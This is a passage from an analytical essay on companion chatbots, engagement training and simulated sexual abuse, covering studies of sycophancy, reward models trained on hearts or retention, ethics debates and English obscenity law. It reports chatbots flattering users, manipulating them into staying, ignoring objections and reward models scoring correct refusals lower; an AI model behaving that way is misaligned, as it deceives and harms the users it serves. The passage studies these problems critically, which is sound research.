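Meta has run a real experiment much like this example, though on its general assistant rather than on sexual role-play. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users would respond to a message with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The reward model sometimes scored correct refusals lower, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused them. The researchers tried to remove such cases from the data with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they kept the cases and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the effect.

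They then trained three versions of the assistant, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was zero in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. In a live test, the second version received 9.7 percent more hearts than the first, and the third 28 percent more. In the paper's results, both scored lower on safety than the first, despite the statement in its introduction that the training maintained safety. The assistant also started ending its messages with gushing goodbyes, which attracted hearts but were of no use to the user.

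OpenAI ran into the same conflict by accident. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The update had made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or satisfy the user where it should object or refuse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

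Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

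OpenAI's published principles already said that its models should not be sycophantic, as McGlynn and colleagues point out. A written principle affects a model only as far as training or the standing instructions enforce it, and in this case the training rewards encouraged sycophancy. In its first post on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training techniques and the model's standing instructions.

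Companion apps have the same problem in a form that is harder to notice. Replika wrote on its blog that votes on messages "can cause the model to prioritize likability over accuracy". If users vote for replies that agree with them, the model may start to agree too readily, even when someone is trying to provoke or abuse it. In the company's example, a user looking for comfort says they aren't good enough, and their Replika agrees.

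To counter this, the company trained the model on several hundred example answers to difficult messages, including ones about violence and sexual abuse. It reported that this worked reasonably well in short contexts, which is a serious limitation for an app whose users talk to the same character for years. Replika still tells users on its help page that their votes help the chatbot learn, but doesn't explain how. McGlynn and colleagues add that sycophancy in a companion is easily mistaken for good service, because users expect a companion to be supportive.

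### Training for longer conversations

Asking people to compare replies is slow and expensive, so Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, tried using whether the user kept talking as a cheaper signal. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, a small, freely available model that they had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. The team trained a separate reward model on the app's conversations to predict whether the user would answer a reply, or would press a button to get a different one. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the software sent the one with the highest score. The team did not retrain the chatbot itself.

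Conversations became up to 70 percent longer. In a thirty-day test on new users, the best reward model increased the share still active on the last day by 30 percent compared with no reward model. The paper attributes the higher retention to the longer conversations, but the link looks weak in its own figures.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
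|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that users rejected did more to keep them on the app than prolonging each conversation. Many users would presumably reject a refusal in the middle of a scene, so this kind of reward model would tend to rank refusals below other replies. The team didn't test this.

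GPT-J is far weaker than the models companion services use now, and the experiment is mainly of historical interest. Irvine and colleagues hoped to build a "data fly-wheel" next, repeatedly using new conversations to improve both the chatbot and the reward model. Meta has since built something very similar.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model for the characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The aim was to increase engagement. After each release, the team sampled users' conversations, filtered them for privacy and safety, and asked annotators which of two replies was more engaging. The answers trained a reward model, which helped train the next generation. The team also predicted whether a user would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to select training examples. Between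 July 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight generations to the public, and seven increased engagement in week-long trials. The best result was a 19.4 percent rise in how deeply people engaged.

Annotators on the project regularly checked for "false refusals", where the model had declined a request it should have fulfilled. The check is reasonable, since a character that refuses to join a harmless murder mystery is useless. But its effect depends on which refusals the company counts as false.

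The Wall Street Journal tested Meta's chatbots in the same period, and the user-made characters it tested probably ran on models from this series. This overlap doesn't show that engagement training caused the sexual conversations with minors' accounts, because lax rules about such accounts could have caused them on their own.

A chatbot can try to keep a user in the conversation without pleasing them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user in all 1,200 farewells, although the abstract calls them "real". It chatted for four exchanges and then announced that it was leaving. In 37 percent of cases the app replied with a manipulative message. Some messages tried to make the user feel guilty, some hinted at what the user would miss, and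 some described the character physically holding the user back. McGlynn and colleagues note that one of the six apps, the wellbeing app Flourish, never sent such messages, so companion apps don't have to manipulate users who try to leave.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Participants stayed out of anger or curiosity, not enjoyment. The messages also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it. A reward model that predicts only whether the user will write back would score an angry reply the same as a happy one, so it could teach a chatbot to provoke its users. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that companies use these tactics on purpose, but a model might also have learned them from its rewards or from the many reluctant goodbyes in fiction.

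Users' accounts suggest that a companion's hold on them doesn't depend on romance. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 248,830 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI companions. Posts about "soulmates" were linked with emotional manipulation and strong attachment, but disruption to daily life came up more often with companions that acted as coaches or guardians. The researchers inferred this from what people chose to post, so the findings can't show that the companions caused the disruption.

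There is less evidence on whether chatbots become more compliant as a relationship goes on. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. It included repeated conversations only for GPT-4.1, which 110 people talked to once a week for four weeks. Over that time, the model asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. With some kinds of distress, it also became more likely to set a boundary or suggest outside help, and less likely to challenge what the user had said.

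Referring someone to outside help isn't really accommodating them, so this result only partly supports the idea that chatbots grow more accommodating. The finding that users with a strong bond to their chatbot received more accommodating replies supports it better, though Chu and colleagues call that comparison exploratory. They also left out role-play in which users weren't speaking as themselves, which is where most simulated abuse would occur, and their method can't show what a company trained its model to do.

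### Ratings and revenue

On character platforms, the people who write characters also compete for users. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, looked at three that let users share characters (Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot) and found that all three display how much people use each character and how they rate it. These numbers can have the same effect as a reward model, without any training. If users abandon a character that keeps refusing, its author can rewrite it, and other authors can copy the characters that do well.

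McGlynn and colleagues cite a creator, quoted in Graphika's research, who wrote an abusive scenario involving a 12-year-old. He said he liked getting likes and that such characters were in high demand. He is only one person, but the chat counts on similar characters suggest he was right about the demand.

The operator also gains from this competition. According to heise online, the operators of Chub AI and similar sites provide the tools while users provide the content, and every new character brings more conversations, data and reach. The article also says that the AI is trained to please the user and to steer the conversation towards sexual violence. That is doubtful for Chub AI, where users can choose between the site's own "uncensored" models and models from several other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. These models were trained differently, so if they all steer a scene towards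 violence, the more likely cause is the character card they share.

Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases, advertising, or a mix of these. Advertising earns more the longer a user stays, because the user sees more adverts. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, but every message uses computing power that the provider has to pay for, so a subscriber who talks all night may be unprofitable. The provider needs people to subscribe and then renew.

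The apps' rewards are consistent with this. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day, according to *Playing Games with My Heart*, and other apps send notifications or have the character express worry about a user who has been away.

Sometimes the commercial motive is much plainer. McGlynn and colleagues report that the site where the Internet Watch Foundation found criminal images gave visitors limited free time with its characters, then charged for unlimited access. The site was selling simulated child sexual abuse, which explains why its chatbots went along without any need for a theory of reward models.

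### Chatbots that displease their users

Pleasing the user does not fully explain how chatbots behave. In many of the Replika reviews in the Drexel study, users complain that the chatbot did not stop when they objected. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns that Replikas start sexual conversations without prompting, and also that they will only agree with the user. Taken literally, these warnings are hard to reconcile, since a chatbot that always agreed would drop the subject when asked to.

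McGlynn and colleagues discuss a woman whose male Replika told her that it had got drunk in a bar and cheated on her. They find this extraordinary in a product that depends on keeping its users happy, and conclude that sexist stereotypes in the training data can override the commercial incentive for sycophancy. They may be right, but other explanations are possible. Infidelity is a common plot in romantic fiction, so a model that continues stories will sometimes produce it. Users also tend to reply to a message like this.

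Training on approval can even lead to unwanted advances, because a reward model learns from many users and applies the result to all of them. Suppose 70 percent of users would score a sexual advance one point above an ordinary reply, and 30 percent would score it one point below. On average, the advance scores 0.4 points higher. With the same starting rate and β as in the earlier example, the chatbot's rate of advances rises from 40 to about 60 percent. If the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart, it also makes more advances to the people who dislike them.

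This could explain a first advance, but not why a chatbot persists after the user has told it to stop and so revealed which group they belong to. The model may have kept flirting because the conversation already contained so much flirtation, or it may have treated the objection as part of the story. Some of the messages may not have come from the model's training. Replika has combined a language model with scripted dialogue, and a blurred picture that leads to a subscription offer looks more like a deliberate sales technique. Only Luka could say how much each of these contributed.

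### Companies that filter anyway

Some providers have restricted sexual content although their customers wanted it. When Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told users that the filters were "here to stay". The blog post *replika your money or your wife* (2023) quotes her statement. Luka soon restored the feature for existing users but not for newer ones, so pleasing customers wasn't its only consideration.

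Character.AI likewise kept its filter despite users' complaints, and later gave up its under-18 users. McGlynn and colleagues quote the company's concern about how open-ended chat affects teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Both companies were under legal pressure when they acted, so outsiders cannot tell how much they were motivated by concern for users. But both accepted a commercial cost, which we would not expect if they cared only about engagement.

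### Four reasons a scene continues

A chatbot can continue an abusive scene for at least four reasons, which need different remedies, though people often blame sycophancy alone.

| Reason | What happens | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | The card or the user calls for the scene, and the model writes it | The behaviour changes when somebody rewrites the card |
| Permissive policy | The provider's rules allow the scene | The rules or standing instructions say so |
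| Sycophancy | Training has made agreement score better than a refusal that the rules require | The model gives way when the user pushes, although it knows the rule in other contexts |
| Engagement design | The provider rewards or builds in whatever prolongs use | The chatbot resists goodbyes, or sends messages to bring the user back |

Chub AI's chatbots act out illegal scenarios mainly because the operator's policy permits it. Its rules tell users to "Abuse the bots, not each other", so a chatbot that acts out a rape between adults is doing what the operator intends. The operator could change its policy, but training the model to be less agreeable would not address the main cause.

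Nie and colleagues report that Meta's role-play models became better at following instructions over successive generations, with the share of replies that violated the character's instructions falling from 26.6 to 5.8 percent. This helps users who want a grumpy detective to stay grumpy. The same skill would make a model better at playing an abuser if a character card described one, unless other training or a filter prevented it.

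A company's policy can also make exceptions for user instructions. OpenAI's principles bar its models from gratuitous abuse of individuals "unless explicitly instructed to do so". McGlynn and colleagues worry that a user could invoke this exception through role-play. Users can't override OpenAI's separate rules against sexual content involving minors, so the exception mostly concerns scenes between adults.

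Character.AI's public rules don't mention rape or incest as elements of a plot, and the company hasn't published anything about when its model should abandon a scene. McGlynn and colleagues argue that the chatbot's sycophantic design makes it more likely to continue, but they acknowledge that Character.AI doesn't disclose whether users' votes affect the training of its model. Sycophancy is a plausible explanation for what investigators saw on the platform, but the character cards and the gaps in the rules could account for much of it.

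### Whether abusive chats become training data

McGlynn and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which abusive role-play trains the next version of a model, which then produces more abuse. They present this as fact in some places and as likely in others, but it is an inference. Character.AI trains its models on user data, according to its privacy policy, and hasn't described any filter that would remove sexual violence first. The company could still filter the data without announcing it, and nobody outside the company has traced an abusive reply back to an earlier user's conversation.

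Replika says it deletes or edits harmful messages before training, and Meta filtered users' conversations for safety before using them in its role-play project. Training a model to imitate an abusive chat would make similar replies more likely, but using the chat as an example of what to avoid could make them rarer.

Even a chat that isn't used as either kind of example can influence a model through users' reactions. If users reward a chatbot for continuing a prohibited scene and reject its refusals, a reward model trained on those reactions can learn to penalise refusals. Meta's experiment with hearts came close to showing this, since its reward model penalised some correct refusals and filtering the data made little difference. However, the experiment used a general assistant, and a safety reward was included to counter this effect.

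Companies can also share the chats they collect. Chai Research removed names and other identifying details from the conversations in its 2023 experiment, then published them as a dataset of 50 million partial conversations, each labelled by whether the user had continued. Anyone could use the dataset to train a chatbot or reward model.

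## Whether simulated abuse does harm

When an adult acts out a rape with a chatbot in private, no real person suffers it. Critics say this makes real abuse more likely, while fewer people say it could make real abuse less likely. Some philosophers think such scenes can be wrong even if they affect nobody else. These arguments all concern scenes that the user wanted. Companion chatbots also harm people more directly, and those harms matter regardless of who is right about private fantasy.

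### Harm to identifiable people

A chatbot that draws a child into sexual talk wrongs that child, whatever anyone does afterwards. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a Common Sense Media estimate that 52 percent of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month. The paper also notes that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. Some of the romantic talk the Wall Street Journal's testers recorded may therefore have complied with Meta's policy.

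It is harder to say how much damage such conversations do. Namvarpour and colleagues, who studied the Replika reviews, summarise research on online sexual harassment by humans. Victims often feel anger, disgust and fear at first, and some later develop anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress. A chatbot may do less damage, since it can't tell a child's classmates or wait outside the school. But it is available at any hour, and many Replika users said the chatbot ignored their objections.

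Those users described discomfort and disgust, and in some cases serious distress. People who had wanted a friend or a kind of therapist were particularly disappointed, and some feared that somebody was watching them. The study can't show how often unwanted advances upset people, because the researchers looked for behaviour that makes a person "feel offended, humiliated or intimidated" and so left out anyone who received an advance and wasn't bothered by it.

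Dependence is another direct harm, and it can develop without any sexual content. Agarwal and colleagues searched their sample of Reddit posts for six signs of behavioural addiction: preoccupation with the companion, using it to regulate mood, spending more and more time with it, anxiety when stopping, disruption to daily life, and relapse after trying to quit. Among posts about companions acting as romantic partners, they linked 38 percent to mood regulation and 15 percent to strong attachment. They found disruption to daily life in 25 percent of posts about coaches and 19 percent of posts about guardians.

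No clinician examined the people who wrote the posts. The posts contained slightly more reports of benefits (11,245) than of harms (10,852). The team sorted companions by role, not by the kind of scene, so its results can't show whether simulated abuse is more habit-forming than other role-play.

Chatbots can also harm people who have never used one. James Florence, the Massachusetts stalker, gave a JanitorAI chatbot his victim's employment history, her husband's name and workplace, and the date of her mother's death, so that it would reveal them to strangers. McGlynn and colleagues also cite reports that people harassing an American politician used Grok to produce violent rape fantasies. It is harder to say whether a user does harm when he acts out a scene with an imitation of a colleague and tells nobody. The colleague will probably never find out, so anyone who thinks he has wronged her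 has to explain how a scene can be wrong without affecting the person it depicts.

### The rehearsal argument

McGlynn and colleagues argue that simulated abuse can desensitise users, let them rehearse abuse of women and girls, and make such abuse seem normal. The argument is strongest when it focuses on what the user does. Someone watching violent pornography sees a scene that other people made, whereas in role-play the user decides what the abuser does, reads the victim's response, and decides what to do next. The chatbot adapts to him and usually complies, and his arousal reinforces each step. On this view, rehearsing abuse strengthens a person's interest in it, or weakens his inhibitions, more than watching it would.

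The argument is that if a platform has millions of users and even a tiny fraction of them act on what they have practised, real people will suffer abuse that would not otherwise have happened.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow had made a similar case about sex robots in *Robots, rape, and representation* (2017). He considers a robot that resembles a woman and can refuse sex, so that its owner can act out a rape. He thinks linking rape with sexual pleasure comes close to Pavlovian conditioning. He also compares the robot to an advertisement. Companies spend billions of dollars associating their products with pleasure, presumably because it works, and he sees no reason why it would not work for rape.

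The comparison with advertising is weaker than it looks, because an advertisement for a soft drink reaches people who have no objection to buying one, whereas most people have a strong moral objection to rape and a fear of prison. Rape fantasies are also much too common to make someone an offender on their own. Danaher's *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse* cites a study of 92 men in which more than 40 percent had them. A defender of the rehearsal argument can correctly reply that it predicts only a small increase in risk, but a small increase is much harder to detect.

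Sparrow also objects that if acting out rape causes rape, acting out murder should cause murder, and millions of people act out murder in computer games. One could answer that games rarely offer a sexual reward for killing, or that role-play is more realistic than most games. But Sparrow notes that realism might weaken the effect, because a schematic fantasy can leave out whatever would make the real act repellent.

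The claim about normalisation applies to groups as well as individuals. McGlynn and colleagues report that Graphika found communities whose members helped each other create characters for abusive sexual scenes, while people who made extremist characters with no erotic purpose seemed to work alone. Creators in these communities can gain status and sometimes money. A user who joins one meets people who treat a fantasy he is ashamed of as an ordinary taste.

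*Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma* (Montefiore and Formosa, 2022) mentions a more direct kind of normalisation, in which child abusers have used CSAM to persuade their victims that abuse is normal. An abuser could presumably use a chatbot in the same way, by showing a child its messages or having the child talk to it. This would harm the child even if the role-play had no effect on the abuser's own desires.

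McGlynn and colleagues warn against repeating the history of sexual deepfakes, when governments and companies largely ignored early warnings. But a deepfake harms the woman it depicts as soon as somebody makes or shares it, whereas the rehearsal argument depends on a theory about what chatbot users will do later.

### The substitution argument

The opposing argument is that people who are sexually attracted to children or to the use of force can't simply decide not to be, and some of them will look for an outlet. Physical abuse and CSAM made with real children have victims, but an invented scene between a user and a chatbot does not. If role-play sometimes replaces either, a ban could lead to more abuse of real people.

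Danaher, a legal scholar who makes a case for criminalising simulated rape and child abuse with robots, accepts that his case would fail if the robots reduced the real crimes. He writes that any such reduction would be worth having, and that researchers should look into the possibility carefully. He also points out that some people advocate chemical castration for those with dangerous sexual interests, and that a robot would be a much less invasive treatment.

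The argument has few prominent defenders. Sparrow refers to remarks attributed to the roboticist Ron Arkin and to Shin Takagi, who has a commercial interest in the claim because his Japanese company, Trottla, makes child-sized sex dolls. Among sexologists, Milton Diamond provides some of the most relevant support. Danaher cites Diamond's 2009 review among the work that found no positive correlation, and possibly a negative one, between pornography and sex crime. But Diamond was reviewing pornography, and his results don't show that abusive role-play would have the same effect.

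People often explain substitution as catharsis, meaning that acting out a desire uses it up. Research on violent games counts against this explanation. Montefiore and Formosa cite Anderson and colleagues, who found that violent games do not help players release aggression, and that players become more aggressive by rehearsing aggressive thoughts and actions. But substitution could work without catharsis, because a man who spends the evening with a chatbot isn't spending it looking for images of real children, even if his desires are no weaker afterwards.

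A more serious objection is that Chub AI does not check whether its visitors would otherwise do something worse. Someone who tries an abusive scene out of curiosity is not using it as a substitute for anything. The substitution argument might therefore justify supervised access for a small group of patients, but it gives little support to a public catalogue. The site that the Internet Watch Foundation investigated also had criminal images alongside its characters, so a visitor looking for a fictional outlet could find them.

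Both arguments could also be right about different people. If a million people used abusive role-play, for example, it might lead 200 of them to commit one offence each that they would not otherwise have committed, and stop 300 others from committing one each. There would be 100 fewer offences overall, but 200 people would have suffered abuse because of the role-play. If the numbers were reversed, there would be 100 more offences. A study that found no overall change could be missing large effects in both directions.

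### What the nearest research shows

Researchers have studied violent games, pornography and CSAM for decades, and each resembles simulated abuse in some respects. Games, for example, are also interactive. Montefiore and Formosa cite a 2015 review by the American Psychological Association that found a consistent link between violent games and more aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and less empathy. The effect was not large, and other influences on a person's life may outweigh it. This gives some support to the idea that people learn from what they act out, but the games were violent, not sexual.

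Research on pornography is closer in content. Danaher surveyed it in 2014 and found mixed results. Several studies, including a field experiment published in 1981, linked pornography to greater tolerance of sexual aggression. Others found little or no link. One of these, a 1997 experiment by Barak and Fisher, tested how interactive computer erotica affected men's attitudes and behaviour towards women. Interactive erotica is the closest of these materials to a chatbot in form, although 1990s software could not write a scene around the user's own words. Many of the studies measured attitudes, and a man can express more tolerance of sexual aggression on a questionnaire without becoming more likely to commit it.

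Some studies in Danaher's survey found that the effect depended on a man's personality or his existing attitudes to sexual aggression. If pornography has little effect on most men but a stronger one on men who are already hostile to women, the average effect will look reassuringly small. People who seek out rape role-play may include more of these hostile men than a typical sample of students or volunteers. Many others may simply like dark fiction, and the averages don't show which group is larger.

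Comparisons between pornography use and national crime figures are weak evidence of pornography's effect on offending. Recorded sex crime can fall as pornography spreads for other reasons, such as better policing, an ageing population or fewer victims going to the police. A negative correlation is consistent with people using pornography instead of offending, but it doesn't show that those who used it would otherwise have offended.

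The research on CSAM is also divided. Danaher cites a study by Bourke and Hernandez in support of the view that using CSAM increases the danger to real children. The study examined how many people convicted of CSAM offences had also physically abused children. He also cites several studies in which possession was only a minor risk factor for later abuse, and one whose results suggested that some online offenders form a separate, low-risk group.

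These studies mostly concern people the police have caught, and someone who has both collected images and abused a child may have done either first. Most of the images also show real children, so the people who collected them had already committed a serious crime and contributed to a trade that has victims. A user of a public character platform may have done neither. We can therefore infer rather little about that user from the findings on CSAM.

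Danaher expected research on robots to be equally ambiguous. His survey sorts studies by the direction of their results, not by size, so it can't show whether any effect is large enough to matter. Eight years later, Montefiore and Formosa found little research on the consequences of virtual child abuse and set the question aside for lack of evidence. In March 2026, McGlynn and colleagues still argued partly by analogy, comparing immersive role-play with virtual reality pornography. Their description of abusive role-play as a rehearsal is a reasonable hypothesis, but they sometimes write as if it were already confirmed.

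### A study that could decide between them

In a good test, researchers would recruit adults who already use chatbots for simulated abuse, to avoid introducing anyone to it. They would randomly assign participants to continue as before, to have sexual role-play with the abusive scenes blocked, or to have no sexual role-play. If the rehearsal argument is right, the group that continues as before should offend the most, whereas the substitution argument implies it should offend the least. The group with only the abusive scenes blocked would help separate the effect of simulated abuse from that of sexual role-play in general.

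The researchers would need to record participants' earlier offences and attitudes, then follow them for several years. They would have to count rapes and child abuse, but also attempts to contact children and the use of real CSAM. They would need a very large number of participants, because few people in any group would commit a serious offence. A standard approximation for the number needed in each group is:

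n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of people who offend in the two groups. The figure 7.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. If 1 percent of one group offended and 1.5 percent of the other, the study would need about 7,700 people in each group. If it relied on police records that captured only one offender in ten, it would need about 78,000 in each. Anonymous questionnaires would capture more offences, but participants would have to trust researchers with confessions that the law in some countries might require them to report.

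Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers supply role-play involving fictional minors, and in some countries supplying it would be a crime. Instead of assigning people to it at random, researchers could study a sudden change by a provider. If a platform blocked all such characters in one country, as Chub AI did with a single character in Germany, researchers could compare its users there with similar users in other countries, before and after the change. They would have to track people who moved to another site, or the comparison would understate the effect.

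The argument about normalisation concerns people who have never used these chatbots but live among those who do, so even a very good study of users would not settle it.

### Whether it is wrong regardless of the effects

Many people feel that acting out child abuse is wrong before hearing any evidence of its effects. Luck (2009), in *The gamer's dilemma*, asks whether they can justify that judgement. Most people don't mind that players routinely murder characters in computer games, because nobody dies. But no child suffers when a player sexually abuses a child character either. If the lack of a victim excuses the murder, it seems to excuse the abuse too, and if the abuse is still wrong, the murder may be as well.

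One response is to accept that both acts are wrong, as *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* does. This view may be less eccentric than it sounds. In *An empirical investigation of the Gamer's Dilemma*, Formosa, Montefiore and colleagues (2024) used a survey experiment to test whether people have the intuitions Luck describes. According to Hemmingsen, respondents judged both acts morally unacceptable, which he thinks softens the dilemma but does not remove it.

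Montefiore and Formosa suggest that players have got used to justified killing, which has filled games since *Space Invaders*. This habit may carry over to murder, so that players accept it by convention and not on moral grounds. That explains only part of the puzzle, because players also rob and lock up innocent characters without much concern.

Others look for a moral difference between the two acts. Bartel argues that a game depicting the sexual abuse of a child is itself child pornography, an older term for CSAM, and not just an imitation of it. Critics answer that no real child is abused to make the game, and that such abuse is the worst feature of child pornography. Levy's work suggests another difference, that such scenes eroticise inequality and so harm women. Patridge objects that our discomfort is surely about children, and Montefiore and Formosa reply that society sexualises children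 too.

Montefiore and Formosa mention in passing a difference between simulated child abuse and simulated murder that is probably the most relevant one for sexual chatbots. Someone who uses a scene of child abuse as its maker intended feels real sexual arousal, even though the child is fictional, while someone who kills a character in a game doesn't usually feel a murderer's satisfaction. This weakens the defence that "it's only a game", though it doesn't prove that the user has done wrong.

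Context also matters. *A New Solution to the Gamer's Dilemma* (2015), by Ali, argues that virtual murder and virtual paedophilia can each be acceptable in a game that tells a fixed story but wrong in a simulation, where players do as they like. Chatbot role-play is closer to a simulation, since the user can take the scene almost anywhere. *Splintering the gamer's dilemma* argues that the words "murder" and "paedophilia" create different expectations about what a player is doing, which biases people's judgement. Few people would think worse of the adults who posed as children to test Character.AI, although the scenes they took part in would look terrible without an explanation.

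Danaher thinks simulated abuse of a robot can be wrong even if the robot has no moral status and the act makes nobody more or less likely to commit a real crime. He draws on Patridge's idea that some images, such as racist caricatures, have a social meaning that no reasonable person can deny. He argues that someone who enjoys a simulated rape either wants the real thing or is insensitive to what rape means in a society where it is common and people often excuse it. In both cases, he argues, the enjoyment reveals a flaw in the person's character.

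This argument applies fairly well to chatbots. Danaher notes that a player helps to create a game's scenes by playing, whereas a reader is not responsible for what a novelist wrote. In role-play, the user writes half of the scene. But another part of Danaher's case depends on the robot being physical. He cites an experiment in which people found it very hard to smash a fake baby's head against a table, although they knew it was not real. He infers that anyone who enjoys abusing a robot must lack this resistance or have suppressed it. Crime novelists routinely write violent scenes, and typing such a scene doesn't require someone to overcome the same physical reluctance.

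Defenders of fantasy argue that playing at something doesn't mean approving of it, and that art would suffer if every imagined act were treated as an endorsement. Sparrow has some sympathy with this, but he points out that we condemn racist images without first asking whether they cause violence. He thinks that regularly enjoying simulated rape reveals a sexist and cruel disposition, even in someone who will never act on it.

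If cruelty to a robot shows that someone is cruel, as Sparrow holds, then kindness to a robot ought to show that someone is kind. Yet Sparrow doubts that patting a robot dog makes anyone a better person, an asymmetry he returns to in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (2020). Peeters and Haselager (2019), in *Designing Virtuous Sex Robots*, are more optimistic about virtue ethics and propose it as a guide to how sex robots should work.

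Sparrow judges the designers most harshly. A user may act on impulse, but building a robot for simulated rape takes a team, money and months of thought, so he believes that building one expresses contempt for women more clearly than using one does. The same reasoning would apply to a company that builds a service around simulated rape, but less clearly to a company whose general-purpose model failed to refuse a request for it.

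### What a scripted refusal changes

A chatbot can't consent, so in a trivial sense all sex with it is without consent. Nobody thinks this makes ordinary erotic role-play a kind of rape. *Is Sex With Robots Rape?* explains the difference by moral status, since today's robots, unlike people, can't be wronged by sex without consent. A user who continues after a chatbot's character says no has not overridden anyone's will.

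The refusal does change what the scene represents, because a character who objects and struggles removes any doubt that the scene depicts rape. Sparrow says that a scene's meaning depends on how other people would understand it, not on what the user privately has in mind. A scripted refusal makes much less difference when the character is a minor. A child can't consent to sex with an adult, so a character card that describes the child as willing still depicts child abuse.

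When two adults act out a rape, the partner who says no in the story has agreed to the scene in real life and can stop it, often with a safe word. Mulert, of the Oxford Internet Institute, examines how such scenes compare morally with simulations that use technology. With a chatbot, there is no second person to consent or be hurt, so the only real consent is the user's. This matters most when the user plays the victim, a case Danaher leaves aside because he doubts it raises the same concerns.

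Sparrow thinks designers of lifelike female robots face a dilemma. A robot that can refuse sex allows its owner to act out rape, but one that always agrees represents a woman who never says no, an idea he thinks contributes to people taking rape less seriously. He concludes that there may be no ethical way to build such a robot unless it looks so much like a machine that nobody would mistake it for a woman.

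A chatbot can also end the role-play. McGlynn and colleagues report that when the journalist Laura Bates introduced a rape scenario on the companion app EVA AI, the character objected but the app didn't end the conversation. The refusal became part of the scene, whereas stopping there would have let the character refuse without giving the user a rape to act out. Danaher similarly suggests that robots should not work for sex until they have given a clear signal of consent. This approach would avoid both sides of Sparrow's dilemma, but it would also prevent consenting adults from playing out a fantasy that many of them have.

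Whether a government should enforce such a design is a separate question. Danaher's argument for criminalisation depends on the premise that the law may regulate a wrong that harms nobody else, and many liberals reject that premise. He presents his case as tentative, but adds that inconclusive evidence may slightly strengthen it, since a ban could help teach men to take refusals seriously. This makes the argument very hard to defeat, because evidence of harm and uncertainty would both support a ban, and only proof of a benefit would count against it.

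Danaher also worries that enforcing a ban on private use would require surveillance of people's homes. He suggests that governments could target manufacturers and suppliers instead. Most chatbot conversations already pass through the provider's servers, so a ban would be easier to enforce than one on robots. Enforcing it against users would still mean reading what they write in private.

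## When the text itself is a crime

Some simulated abuse may already be a crime under laws written for books, photographs and letters. These laws are awkward to apply to a chatbot because no single person writes the text.

Suppose an adult writes a character card for sexual role-play with an invented 13-year-old and publishes it on a character platform. Another adult then chats with the character in private. The card and the chat contain only text, and no real child is involved. Whether the card's author, the user and the company that runs the platform have each committed a crime depends on the country.

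### England and Wales

English law has several offences for sexual images of children, but McGlynn and colleagues explain that none of them applies to a text-only scene. Prosecutors would have to rely on obscenity law or on an offence of misusing communications networks. McGlynn and colleagues think both could apply to chatbots, but no court has tested their interpretation, which is based on the law as it stood on 9 March 2026.

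The Obscene Publications Act 1959 makes it a crime to publish an obscene article. Transmitting electronically stored data counts as publishing it, even if only one person receives it. English courts have applied the Act to comments in a chat room and to an online conversation between two people about the sexual abuse of very young children. An article is obscene if it tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to read it. Affecting their thoughts is enough, even if it doesn't lead them to act, and it makes no difference if they were already fairly corrupt. The Crown Prosecution Service advises that material showing sexual activity is likely to be obscene if the activity is itself a crime.

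The offence seems to cover the card's author, since other people can read the card and the sex it sets up would be a serious crime. The author could object that a conviction violates the right to freedom of expression. In *Perrin v UK*, a man convicted of publishing obscene material on a website lost that argument at the European Court of Human Rights, although the acts in the material were legal. The Court considered, among other things, that anyone could see the material on a free preview page. McGlynn and colleagues infer that a challenge would be even less likely to succeed if the scenario depicts a crime. This is convincing for a card in a public catalogue, which anyone can come across, but less so for a private chat, which nobody else can see.

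The Act is also harder to apply to the user who chats, because there has to be a person whom the user's messages could corrupt. McGlynn and colleagues rule out the company because a company can't be depraved. They suggest that the chatbot might count as the person, since users' messages may go into its training and affect its later replies, but they concede that this argument would need determined police and an adventurous court. The argument is weak because the Act concerns people who read, see or hear something. The chatbot's replies fit the Act better because they reach a human reader, but the company, not the user, would be their publisher.

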